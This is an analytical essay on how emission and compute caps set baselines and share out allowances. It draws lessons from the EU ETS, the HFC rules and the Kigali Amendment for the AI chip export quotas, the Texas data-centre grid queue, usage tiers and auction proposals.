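Emissions in 2005 were about 4% below the allowances that governments had handed out, according to Buchner and Ellerman's *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (2007). The journal version (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008), which adds a second year of data, puts the gap at about 3%. Energy Risk's *Is the EU ETS working?* puts the surplus at close to 100 million allowances in 2005 and more than 60 million in 2006, when emissions rose by about 1%.

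A surplus of allowances may mean that the cap was too loose or that firms cut emissions because allowances had a price. To tell these apart, Buchner and Ellerman estimated what firms would have emitted without the market, using economic activity and trends in energy use and in carbon per unit of energy. Suppose governments issue 104 allowances and plants emit 100 tonnes. If plants would otherwise have emitted 103 tonnes, firms cut three tonnes and governments issued one allowance too many, but if they would have emitted 101, firms cut one tonne and the excess is three allowances. An error of 2% in the estimate therefore reverses the conclusion about which explanation mattered more. Energy Risk judged that generous allocation mattered more than cuts by firms, and that the rise in emissions in 2006 confirmed this.

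We can't tell from the surplus whether plant owners exaggerated their past emissions, governments were too generous to their own industries, or growth forecasts were too high. Whatever the reason, the allowance price fell by more than half within weeks of the first reports in spring 2006. By the end of 2007 it was close to zero, because firms could not carry spare allowances into the next period.

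For 2008 to 2012, the European Commission used verified emissions from 2005 to cut the totals governments had proposed. This tightened the second cap, but it also confirmed that emissions during the scheme would affect later allocations, as a cautious power company might have suspected in 2004. From 2013, the EU relied mainly on auctions and on benchmarks for output.

### A base period that had already ended

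The American phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, avoided several of these problems. AHRI's *Summary EPA HFC Allocation Rule* (2023), from the trade body for makers of heating and cooling equipment, sets out the method that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 2021. The agency averages each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, which need not be consecutive, and then calculates:

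company's share = company's average ÷ sum of all companies' averages

A company's share applies to the year's general pool of allowances. A company whose best three years were 10, 12 and 14 units has an average of 12, and if all the companies' averages add up to 240, it receives 5% of the pool. Importing more today does not increase its share. EPA must announce the next year's allowances by 1 October, according to its *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021), and the national total falls in steps to 15% of its baseline by 2036.

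The agency left out 2020, the year Congress passed the law. It considered that year unrepresentative because of HFC stockpiling and COVID-19. IGas, a refrigerant company, challenged the exclusion in court. It argued in its brief that nothing in the record supported the claim about stockpiling, that companies had reasons to stockpile long before Congress took an interest, and that averaging would have dealt with an unusual year.

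Averaging would have solved only part of the problem, because a rule that counts the highest years will count any inflated year inside the base period. If the company in the example had stockpiled 30 units in 2020, its best three years would have become 12, 14 and 30. Its average would have risen from 12 to 18.7, increasing its claim by 56%.

Past activity still affected whether a company qualified for allowances. At first, a company had to have produced or imported HFCs in 2020, although the agency would consider those with exceptional reasons for inactivity. ACHR News' *EPA Finalizes 2024-2028 HFC Allocation Rule* reports that for the 2024 to 2028 allowances, a company had to have done so in 2021 and 2022. This gives companies a reason to stay in business, but not to import more than a token amount.

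The agency also set aside allowances for new entrants, certain specialised users, and small importers that it discovered late, according to ACHR News' *EPA Issues HFC Refrigerant Allowances for 2022*. Companies could trade allowances, but had to give up some as an offset when they did. The later rule moved the earlier entrants into the general pool, so the reserve gave them a way in without permanently giving them a lesser status.

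Baselines based on old records can still need correcting. EPA's *Regulatory Actions for Allowance Allocation and Reporting* describes how the agency revised the national production baseline after learning that companies had destroyed or transformed more HFCs from 2011 to 2013 than it had counted. The correction took effect in 2024 and lowered the baseline by 0.005%, which is trivial compared with the European surplus.

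EPA's HFC phasedown rule did nothing to stop the free allowances from enriching established firms. Most of the 2022 allowances went to chemical manufacturers. In ACHR News' *HVACR Industry Responds to EPA's HFC Phasedown Rule*, Carl Grolle, who runs a refrigerant recycling company, complained that producers and importers had received all the financial power and considerable control of the market.

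### When countries negotiate the baseline

Countries negotiate their baselines, and a negotiated baseline can be so high that the cap doesn't restrict use. Under the Kigali Amendment, the international agreement that limits HFCs, China has had to keep its use at or below a baseline since 2024, and that limit must fall by 10% by 2029. HVAC&R News' *China's HFC emissions on the rise* reports that China's use in 2023 was 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 85% of the baseline. This implies a baseline of about 905 million tonnes, which left room for use to grow by nearly 18%. Even after the 10% reduction, the limit would be about 815 million tonnes, which is more than China used in 2023.

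*China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*, from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, objects that a treaty meant to reduce these gases allows China to emit more of them. One cause may be the formula used to set baselines. International Climate Initiative's *The 'HCFC adder' in the Kigali Amendment baseline calculation* (2021) explains that developing countries may calculate their baselines by adding 65% of the HCFCs they consumed in 2009 and 2010 to their HFC use. HCFCs are older refrigerants that damage the ozone layer and are often replaced by HFCs. Many countries gave up HCFCs faster than expected, with international funding, and ended up with baselines that were far too high.

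Suppose a country used 100 units of HCFCs a year in 2009 and 2010, and by the HFC base period it had replaced 60 of them with HFCs. It still uses 100 units of refrigerant a year in total, but its baseline is 125 because the formula counts some of the same cooling twice, adding 65 units for its earlier HCFC use to the 60 units of HFCs.

Negotiators also adopted the amendment in 2016, but the HFC base years for China and most other developing countries were 2020 to 2022, so those countries had several years to raise their use. The spare room doesn't prove that any of them did so deliberately, since the addition for HCFCs would have created some of it anyway.

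The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 used 1990 as the base year for most industrial countries, so they could no longer raise their baselines by emitting more. But industry in the former Soviet Union had collapsed since 1990, and Russia and Ukraine accepted targets that let their emissions return to the 1990 level. This left them with large surpluses of emission allowances that did not result from climate policy.

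At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, negotiators agreed on a battleship ratio of five each for the United States and Britain to three for Japan, which broadly followed the fleets each country already had. They therefore had to decide which ships counted as existing. Japan had commissioned the battleship *Mutsu* a few weeks before the conference opened, and the Americans wanted it scrapped as unfinished. Japan kept the ship, and in return the Americans completed two more and the British built two new ones. An agreement that limited each country's AI chips to its current stock would probably lead to similar arguments over whether to count chips on order and data centres under construction.

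### What carries over to AI

The paper mills are the closest match for how quickly an AI company could raise its use. Just as Lincoln needed only to turn down a generator, a developer with idle chips needs only to start more jobs, and its main cost would also be electricity. A developer whose chips are already busy could inflate its total only by renting or buying more chips, which is closer to building a new boat.

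If AI compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning forecast, setting the total slightly too high would do little harm, provided that the cap didn't rise as well. The industry would absorb a surplus like Europe's 4% in about ten days, and one like China's 18% in about six weeks. But companies' shares would go out of date much sooner than they do for refrigerants, where figures from 2011 to 2019 will still determine allowances in 2028. Suppose one developer used 90 units in 2025 and another used 10. If the first doubles its use each year and the second grows fivefold, they will want 360 and 250 units in 2027. Shares based on 2025 use would give the second developer 10% of the allowances when it accounts for 41% of the demand.

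Companies could more easily inflate their figures for a more recent base year. The American HFC rule suggests keeping the old figures and correcting for their age with a reserve of allowances. An AI reserve would need to be much larger than one for refrigerants, and it would need to be open to companies that had grown quickly as well as to new ones.

With so few leading AI developers, each would have a strong reason to complain if another inflated its use. If five developers shared a fixed total, one developer's inflated use would reduce the others' allowances. In New England, all electricity customers shared the cost of the false cuts, so no single customer lost enough to investigate. But the developers would have little evidence for a complaint, since a rival's pointless computing is much harder to spot than floodlights over an empty stadium. Small numbers also make the choice of base year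 more political, because every company can work out who gains from each candidate year, and a loser can afford to fight the decision in court, as IGas did.

Records are probably the weakest point. The commission could prove its case against Lincoln because the grid operator, not the mill, held the hourly readings. For AI, electricity suppliers hold comparable records, but their meters miss power that a company generates itself, and the two mills exploited that gap. A data centre with its own gas turbines could turn them down during a base period and appear to use more power, unless the regulator also metered the turbines.

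Even perfect meters would show only that use had risen. To establish Lincoln's motive, the commission relied on emails, sworn testimony and the fact that the company's conduct made no commercial sense except as a way to raise its baseline. An auditor could similarly ask whether an AI company would have run the same jobs if they had earned no allowances. The answer may be clear for a calculation that someone repeats all night and deletes in the morning, but it would be much less clear for a research experiment with a small chance of success.

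## What limits on AI chips, power and model use have done so far

Government limits on AI chips and data centres have so far provided more evidence about how officials choose a baseline than about how companies respond to one. The United States dropped its limits on chip exports to most countries two days before exporters had to comply, and none of the chips it approved for China under a later quota had shipped by May 2026. Texas stopped approving new data centres to check the requests it had already received. AI companies and research centres also limit their users, some by rewarding past use and others by penalising it.

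### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited AI chip exports to most countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes its three tiers. The United States and 18 allies faced few restrictions, while China, Russia and about 20 other places could expect to be refused. Every other country received an allocation of chips.

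The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100's TPP is about 16,000 (2,000 × 8). Each country in the middle tier could import up to 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country that chose chips twice as fast could import half as many.

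Buyers could also get chips in three other ways, each with its own limit.

| Route | Limit | Approximate number of H100s | Counts towards the country's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000, or 100,000 if the government gives the US certain assurances | Yes |
| Small order | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| National authorisation | A set amount per company in each country | Up to 320,000 | No |
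| Universal authorisation, for companies based in the top tier | 25% of the company's own computing power across the middle tier, and 7% in any one country | Depends on the company | No |

Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports the figure for national authorisations and the exemption for small orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, confirmed in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that chips for authorised companies would not count against a country's allocation.

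The allocation therefore limited only certain buyers, so a country could end up with far more than 50,000 chips. If three American cloud companies owned a million chips each, they could together install 210,000 in Malaysia. Ten local buyers that each placed the largest order that still counted as small every year would add 51,000 over three years.

The limits for universal authorisation had a rolling baseline because they rose with the company's total computing power. A company at its 7% limit in one country could install another chip there after adding about 13 elsewhere. This favoured companies that already had many chips. A cloud company with a million chips could put 70,000 in one middle-tier country, while a company with 100,000 could put only 7,000 there, however many customers it had. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

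The country allocations, by contrast, ignored past use, so no country could get a larger allocation by using more chips, and heavy users had no advantage over countries that were just starting. But a uniform limit also ignores a country's size. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* objected that India and the Solomon Islands would get the same amount and predicted a "compliance nightmare". An allocation of 50,000 chips is about one for every 16 Solomon Islanders or one for every 29,000 Indians.

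Countries that had bought chips early still had an advantage. The regulation in the online federal code, eCFR, calls the allocation a limit on the "cumulative installed base" but does not count chips exported before 2025. If one country had 30,000 chips before 2025 and another had none, the first could reach 80,000 under ordinary licences and the second only 50,000.

The count began on 1 January, 12 days before the announcement, which should have discouraged a last-minute rush. However, the regulation counts chips licensed from 2025, while the bureau's public guidance refers more broadly to exports. Buyers in many middle-tier countries didn't need a licence until 15 May, so if unlicensed purchases did not count, they had four months to stock up. Some companies also knew the terms before the announcement. Oracle, which rents out computing power around the world, had already attacked a draft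 in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025).

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. The bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* points out that the bureau still had not formally repealed the rule when it issued new terms for China in January 2026. The country allocations therefore remained in the code, and a company that reads only the code could believe that an unenforced cap applies.

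The rule never took full effect, so the evidence about it consists of predictions. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that capped countries would have a reason to turn to open-source AI, with China as its leading contributor. That may well have happened under a lasting cap, but countries' behavior during four months of warning can't show how they would have behaved over three years.

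### A quota based on American purchases

The 2026 terms for China use a baseline that Chinese buyers can't raise by using more. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more capable relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue (Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026)). Until then, officials had refused such sales by default, but they now review each application individually.

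The official text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), confirms that the amount China may receive depends on sales in the United States. For each type of chip, the exporter has to show that:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to customers in the US for use there

The American total counts chips shipped from the first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers by then, it could export up to 500,000 to China, provided it met the other conditions, such as not letting the exports delay American orders.

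Chinese companies gain nothing under this formula by running pointless work on the chips they have. Nvidia, however, has an incentive to sell more chips in the United States, because every two it sells there allow it to sell one more in China. Suppose it makes $10,000 on each H200 sold in China and has Chinese buyers waiting. An extra American sale is then worth another $5,000 to Nvidia, and it can offer American customers a discount of up to that amount. Such discounts are less wasteful than running idle machines to raise a baseline, since someone in the United States gets a useful chip. But they could lead American companies to buy older chips than they otherwise would.

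Unlike a share of current American computing power, the baseline never falls, even if American companies scrap their H200s. It stops growing when they switch to newer chips, and China can eventually use up the rest of its quota. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales and therefore a quota of zero. The bureau wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Counting each chip model separately does more than that, because American companies can also buy faster chips that China can't get under these terms.

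Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports on licensing records that a House committee released on 19 November. The records show that chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026 and that the bureau approved 879,868, or about a quarter. The requests suggest strong demand, but they are weak evidence of how many chips buyers would have bought. A company that expects officials to cut its order has a reason to ask for more than it needs, and asking takes little effort.

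The approvals do not show whether the 50% limit held anyone back. Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms* cites a Washington Post report that nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips were approved. If they were all H200s, Nvidia would have needed American shipments of about 1.16 million chips to export them all. Without the American sales figures, an outsider can't tell how close Nvidia was to the limit.

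Officials may also have capped how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier. According to Hindustan Times, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each received approval for about 75,000 Nvidia chips. Subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, along with the ride-hailing company DiDi, each received approval for a similar number from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. The repeated figure looks like a cap, although the January rule doesn't contain one. An equal cap avoids rewarding past use, but it gives a ride-hailing company the same limit as one of the world's largest social media companies. It also gives buyers a reason to apply through several companies.

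Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. Nvidia later said that it had stopped sending H200s to China, but gave no reason in its earnings report. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips eventually reached China. So although the quota has existed since January, nobody can yet say whether it has changed how much computing Chinese companies do.

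Companies reacted much faster to the rules that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November. The rules restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres and require a licence when a Chinese company has a foreign manufacturer make advanced chips for it. Within days, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC held back some shipments while they waited for licences, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. These reactions show that companies respond when a rule blocks a particular route, but they provide little evidence about baselines, because the new rules require permission and set no quantity.

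Congress may replace the quota before anyone can observe its effects. In late November, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal under discussion, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

### The queue for power in Texas

Texas also stopped approving new grid connections for data centres because so many companies were asking for electricity. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre project waiting to join the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). No more may proceed until the audit is complete, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026).

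Companies had asked for about 474 gigawatts (GW), roughly 90% of it for data centres. Utility Dive reports that the total was more than five times the highest demand the ERCOT grid had ever met.

Much of the queue probably consists of projects that nobody will build. Clean Power Press (2026), a small energy site, reports that ERCOT and the state's utility commission found many speculative or duplicate requests, with developers asking for power at several substations for the same data centre. It doesn't count the duplicates, so the 474 GW of requests can't be converted into a forecast.

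A queue that serves people in order of arrival uses the date of application as its baseline. It rewards companies for applying early, including those that don't yet know whether they will build. An invented example shows why one company might apply many times. Suppose a developer wants a single data centre, and an early connection is worth $50 million to it. Each request costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others. The first request is worth $5 million on average. The second is worth $4.5 million, because it helps only if the first one fails. In general, request number n is worth:

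$50 million × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1)

This stays above $1 million up to the sixteenth request. The developer would therefore file 16 requests for one data centre, and planners would see 16 times the real demand. If other developers did the same, the queue would grow and each request would have a lower chance of success. A company that filed only one request for each data centre would wait longer.

A deposit that is refunded when a company accepts a connection could discourage this without penalising companies that need every connection they request. If the developer also lost a $50 million deposit each time it turned down a connection, it would file only five requests. The deposit has to be large, though, because filing even five requests for one connection overstates the need fivefold.

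ERCOT had already begun to move away from first-come, first-served. In May, according to Seyfarth, it was developing a process that gave more weight to how ready a project was to connect. This makes it harder to win a place with an application alone. But it also makes developers compete earlier, since they may buy land or order equipment to look ready before they know whether they need the site. Large companies can more easily afford this.

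Besides checking for duplicate requests, the audit requires developers to report details including water use, tax breaks, cooling technology and ownership, according to E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*. Ownership is the most useful of these for finding inflated demand, because it can reveal that one company is behind several requests. A speculative project with one owner who reports honestly could still pass the audit.

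The pause immediately led the grid operator, ERCOT, to suspend the notices it had planned to send on 7 August telling large projects how it had classified them, and to postpone its study of the first group (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Later that month, ERCOT told regulators that 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centres, would have to go through the audit, which would take several months (Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*).

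None of this shows yet how developers respond. If many withdraw their requests when they have to name their owners, that would be good evidence that the old queue rewarded speculation. The queue could also shrink for other reasons, such as developers giving up on real projects because of the delay.

The pause also favours companies that connected before August. They keep their power while newcomers wait, as under a grandfathered cap that gives existing users 100% of their past use and new ones nothing. An existing data centre can still increase its computing by installing more efficient chips. A developer with no site of its own would most likely rent from one of these companies, which can charge more while the supply of new sites is frozen.

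### Limits on customers and employees

AI companies limit how much customers can use their models, and some raise the limits for customers who have spent more. Software developers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In 2025 OpenAI placed API customers in tiers based on how much they had paid in total and how long ago they had first paid. The highest tier required $1,000 in total payments and at least 30 days since the first payment. Customers in higher tiers could send more requests and more text each minute.

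This baseline depends on past consumption and never falls. A customer that spent $1,000 last year and has since stopped outranks a start-up that began last week and urgently needs capacity. But the advantage is small, because a start-up with money can catch up within a month, and spending more after reaching the top tier does not raise its published limits. Allocating capacity in proportion to past spending would be much more likely to entrench the largest customers.

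The tiers also give a customer just below a threshold a reason to spend a little more. Anthropic's 2025 tiers avoided some of the waste this could cause because they counted the credit customers had bought, whether or not they had used it. A customer could therefore move up by paying in advance, without running unnecessary requests. A regulator could similarly ask a company for a deposit as proof that it is serious, instead of looking at how much computing it has done. The published tiers don't show how many customers spent more in order to move up.

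In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers to its Claude models, starting at the end of August. Based on use at the time, it expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It said the limits were a response to people who ran its programming tool continuously and to some who shared or resold accounts. It also said one customer on a $200 monthly plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

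Each plan's limit depended on its price, so heavy use one week did not earn a subscriber more the next. The limit still left a smaller incentive to waste capacity, because any unused allowance expired at the end of the week. A subscriber with a third of the allowance left on the last day could run a low-value job at no extra cost. Letting subscribers carry over some unused capacity would remove that incentive, but the provider would have to be ready for many people to use their saved capacity in the same week.

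Heavy users complained online, and some said the company was punishing paying customers for the conduct of a few. Complaints are poor evidence of behaviour, because people who never reach a limit have no reason to post about it, and people who threaten to cancel often stay. Anthropic's estimate of 5% is more informative, but it is the company's own figure and describes use before the limits began. Measuring the limits' effect would require data on how much those subscribers used the service afterwards, and whether they paid for extra use or moved to a competitor.

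Employers who pay for their staff's AI use can create the same incentives by setting a target to encourage that use or a budget to restrain it. In April 2025, for example, the head of the online-shopping company Shopify told staff that their AI use would count in performance reviews. If a company measured that use in tokens, an employee could improve her score by asking for longer answers than she needed.

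If a team expects its next budget to match its current use, it has a reason to run pointless work, just as a company does under a rolling baseline. Giving each team a standard amount and approving more for particular projects would avoid this, although someone would have to judge the projects.

### Fair-share scheduling, the reverse of grandfathering

Universities and research laboratories often let many scientists share one large computer. When more jobs are waiting than the machine can run, scheduling software decides which to start first. Under fair-share scheduling, people who have recently used more than their share move down the queue. One formula offered by Slurm, a widely used scheduling program, is:

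F = 2^(−U ÷ S)

F is the user's fair-share score, and a higher score means higher priority. U is the user's share of everyone's recent computing, and S is the share the machine's managers have assigned to that user. Someone who has used nothing recently scores 1, and someone who has used exactly the assigned share scores 0.5. Schedulers usually combine this score with other factors, such as how long a job has waited.

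Suppose Ana and Ben each have a right to half of the machine. Ana has recently used 80 units of computing and Ben has used 20, so their fractions of the total are 0.8 and 0.2. Their scores are:

Ana: 2^(−0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.33

Ben: 2^(−0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.76

If both submit a job now, Ben's will normally start first. If the managers had instead allocated 90 allowances in proportion to past use, Ana would have received 72 and Ben 18. Ana also can't improve her position by running pointless jobs, although she could under a rolling baseline. Another 20 units would raise her recent use to 100 and lower her score to 0.31.

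Old use gradually stops counting. If the scheduler halves its weight every week, Ana's 80 units will count as 40 a week from now, and Ben's 20 will count as 10. If Ana runs nothing that week and Ben uses another 30 units, which still count almost in full, each will have about 40, and both their scores will be close to 0.5. Ana's heavy use delays her only temporarily, and she keeps her right to half of the machine.

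Fair-share scheduling doesn't reduce total computing, so by itself it wouldn't save energy or slow AI research. If Ben has no work to run, Ana can use the whole machine, because a low score matters only when someone else is waiting. The method is well suited to rationing scarce capacity, for example on a public cloud service like the one California's advisers want to fund.

It also creates its own incentives. Ana could cheat by running jobs through a colleague's account, which managers can limit by scoring whole research groups together. She could also run fewer jobs for a few weeks before a large project to raise her score. This is mostly harmless on a shared machine, since other people use the time she gives up.

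Applying the idea to AI developers would be harder, because they mostly run their own chips and don't wait in a common queue. A regulator that approved large training runs one at a time could still give priority to developers that had recently done less training. A company that postponed a training run out of caution would then move towards the front of the queue, whereas under grandfathering it would lose part of its future allowance. But the regulator would also need a separate limit on total training, or the developers at the back of the queue would just train their models a little later.

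## Other ways to share out a cap

A regulator that caps AI developers' computing has to divide the total among them in advance, because they don't wait in a common queue. To compare the possible rules, suppose that last year firm A used 600 units of computing, B used 300, C used 100, and D, a new firm, used none. The regulator caps next year's total at 800 units.

A benchmark allocation also depends on how much the firms produced. Firm A served 500 tasks for customers, B served 350 and C served 150. One allowance per task would total 1,000, more than the cap, so the regulator lowers the benchmark to 0.8 allowances per task.

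| Rule | A | B | C | D | What firms would do to get more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 480 | 240 | 80 | 0 | A, B and C run extra work in any year that may count. D buys a firm with a record. |
| Equal shares | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | Each firm splits into several companies. |
| Benchmark of 0.8 per task | 400 | 280 | 120 | 0 | A, B and C serve more tasks or divide them into smaller ones. D gives its service away to build a record. |
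| 10% reserve for entrants, the rest grandfathered | 432 | 216 | 72 | 80 | A, B and C run extra work or set up subsidiaries that count as new. D exaggerates its plans. |

Grandfathering gives the three older firms 80% of what they used last year, regardless of how many tasks they completed. A needed 1.2 units per task and C only 0.67, so the benchmark gives A 80 fewer allowances than grandfathering does and divides those 80 between the other two. C ends up with more than it used last year.

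Under equal shares, a firm's history and size don't affect its allocation. A loses two-thirds of its computing, while C gets twice as much as it used. If A split into two companies, each of the five claimants would get 160 allowances, so A's two halves would hold 320 between them. The rule is most defensible for a few developers of similar size, and it needs a strict definition of a separate firm.

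*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, applies five tests to any AI rule, and two of them bear directly on this choice. A rule should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers, and it should not be easy to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. Grandfathering does badly on both. If B had limited itself to 150 units last year out of caution, its allocation would fall from 240 to 141, and most of the difference would go to A. Under equal shares, B's caution would not reduce its allocation. Under the benchmark, the result would depend on whether B held back on research or turned customers away.

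### What a benchmark should count

Before setting a benchmark, the regulator has to decide what counts as output. An AI company's output has no natural unit comparable to a tonne of steel.

If the regulator counted FLOPs, as Bornstein and Bedi propose, the benchmark in this example would give the firms 480, 240 and 80, the same as under grandfathering.

Tokens are closer to what customers receive, but a firm can produce more of them without helping anyone. If A's answers were twice as long as its rivals', A would produce 1,000 of the industry's 1,500 units of text and get 533 allowances instead of 400 for the same 500 tasks. A could also change how its model splits up text, so that the same answer contained more tokens. And since a token from a small, cheap model would count as much as one from a large model, a firm could raise its count by having a small model write text that nobody reads.

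Counting tasks removes the reward for long answers but rewards small jobs instead. If C divided every job in two, it would report 300 tasks and its allocation would rise from 120 to 209. Firms would also prefer easy work, because correcting a sentence and reviewing a 200-page contract each count as one task. A company that specialised in contracts would run short of allowances and might drop its most demanding customers.

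A regulator could set a separate benchmark for each service, such as one for a minute of transcribed speech and another for a page of translation. That works for services that change slowly, but for new ones the regulator would have to rely on companies' own estimates of how much computing they need. Counting only work that an unrelated customer paid for would make it harder for a company to pad its total with pointless work, because it would have to find a buyer. But two companies could still buy such work from each other.

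The output of capability research is a more capable model, so under a cap on research, a benchmark that gave allowances for each improvement would reward what the cap is meant to slow. Benchmarks are therefore an option for caps on energy use or customer service, but probably not for the caps on automated research that dominate the 2026 proposals.

### Reserves for new firms

Grandfathering and benchmarks both leave D with no allowances, and a reserve is the simplest fix. In the example, the reserve takes 48 allowances from A, 24 from B and eight from C, so D can start work without buying allowances from its competitors.

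The main difficulty is deciding who counts as new. If A set up a subsidiary that qualified and split the reserve equally with D, A would get 40 allowances back and lose almost nothing. The regulator would have to check who owns an applicant, who finances it and whose models it runs. It should also ask for evidence that an applicant can use what it requests, since a first-come, first-served reserve would attract speculative requests, as the Texas grid queue did.

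Lawmakers also have to decide what happens to unclaimed allowances. If they go back to A, B and C, those firms profit whenever an entrant fails. Cancelling them or holding them for the next year avoids this. An entrant also needs a way into the main pool, as under the American HFC rule. Otherwise it will depend on the regulator's discretion every year.

An AI firm that held back on purpose is in much the same position as a new one. A reserve could provide for both. The regulator would then need records made at the time showing that a firm had postponed a planned training run, because any company with a small baseline would be tempted to claim later that it had held back out of caution.

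### Auctions

In an auction, the government sells the allowances instead of giving them away for free. Firms state how many they want and how much they would pay for each, and the highest bids win until all 800 are gone. In one common format, every winner pays the same price, set by the lowest winning bid.

Suppose A bids $5 each for 500 allowances, B bids $4 for 200, D bids $3 for 100 and C bids $2 for 100. A, B and D get all the allowances they bid for at $3 each, C gets none, and the government collects $2,400. Last year's use doesn't affect the result. A has no reason to run its machines day and night to double its past use, because it would still pay $3 for every allowance.

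The firms pay the government, and their customers bear some of the cost through higher prices. Customers might still pay higher prices if the allowances were free, because A gives up $3 whenever it uses an allowance it could have sold, and it will try to recover that from the customer. But under grandfathering, A would keep the money instead of the government, because it would receive allowances worth $1,440 for free.

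An auction removes the advantage of past use but still favors firms with more money. A wins 500 allowances here, slightly more than the 480 it would have got from grandfathering. That would be sensible if A's customers valued the computing most. But suppose D could earn $6 from each of 200 allowances and bid only $3 for 100 because it could borrow only $300. With better credit, it would have outbid everyone. A firm with rich investors can also bid more than its current customers would justify, hoping to earn the money back if it beats its rivals.

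The government could let small firms pay in instalments, or reserve some allowances for them. Either measure would help D, but it would also give larger firms a reason to bid through small ones.

Training runs raise a further problem, because part of a run may be worth nothing. If B needs 200 allowances to finish training a model and wins only 150, it has paid $450 and has no model. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) recommends combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can attach conditions to their offers, such as requiring an uninterrupted stretch of computing or accepting interruptions if somebody else needs the data centre urgently. The article is about selling computing time, but the same method would let B bid for 200 allowances or none. The problem would be less serious if B could resell the 150.

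### Plan A's permits for compute and robots

The largest proposed auction of this kind is part of Plan A, the US-Chinese deal in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. The project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) quote its terms in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. Countries would confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and cap their total production of robots and compute. They would auction permits to build either, and the owners could trade the permits freely. The revenue would go to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

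According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, production could grow fourfold a year under the plan. In 2032 the American cap would be 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s. A permit for one robot would cost around $200,000 that year, and each citizen would receive a dividend of $45,000. The reviewer would expect a higher permit price on the plan's own assumptions. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise a podcast about the plan, describe the growth limit as one doubling a year, but they may be referring to the economy as a whole.

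The figures for 2032 are reasonably consistent. If the government sold all 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of 340 million Americans. Selling compute permits would add to this total, and any permits sold in earlier years would reduce it. If the government grandfathered the permits instead, most of that $16 trillion would go to whoever owned the most robots when the cap began.

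Growiec and colleagues read the plan as a tax on capital combined with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. A company that pays $50,000 for a robot and $200,000 for the permit has to earn back $250,000, as if the government taxed the robot at 400%. The dividend rises and falls with permit revenue, which ultimately depends on the income from machines. In their model, almost all income comes from machines once AI can do all essential work, because compute and robots are then the scarcest input. A payment tied to that income would keep growing, whereas revenue from a tax on AI software would eventually become insignificant.

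They also note that permits are harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because the company has to pay before it builds anything and inspectors already watch the zones. But the plan shares out only the proceeds, so a narrow group would still own the machines. Giving every citizen a stake in the machines would spread ownership too. Their model doesn't cover how companies compete, so it can't predict which of them would win the permits.

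A rich firm that buys many permits would be less of a problem under Plan A than under most caps, because Plan A would make all AI research public and aims to let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A domestic cap that auctioned research compute but let each developer keep its methods secret would lack that safeguard.

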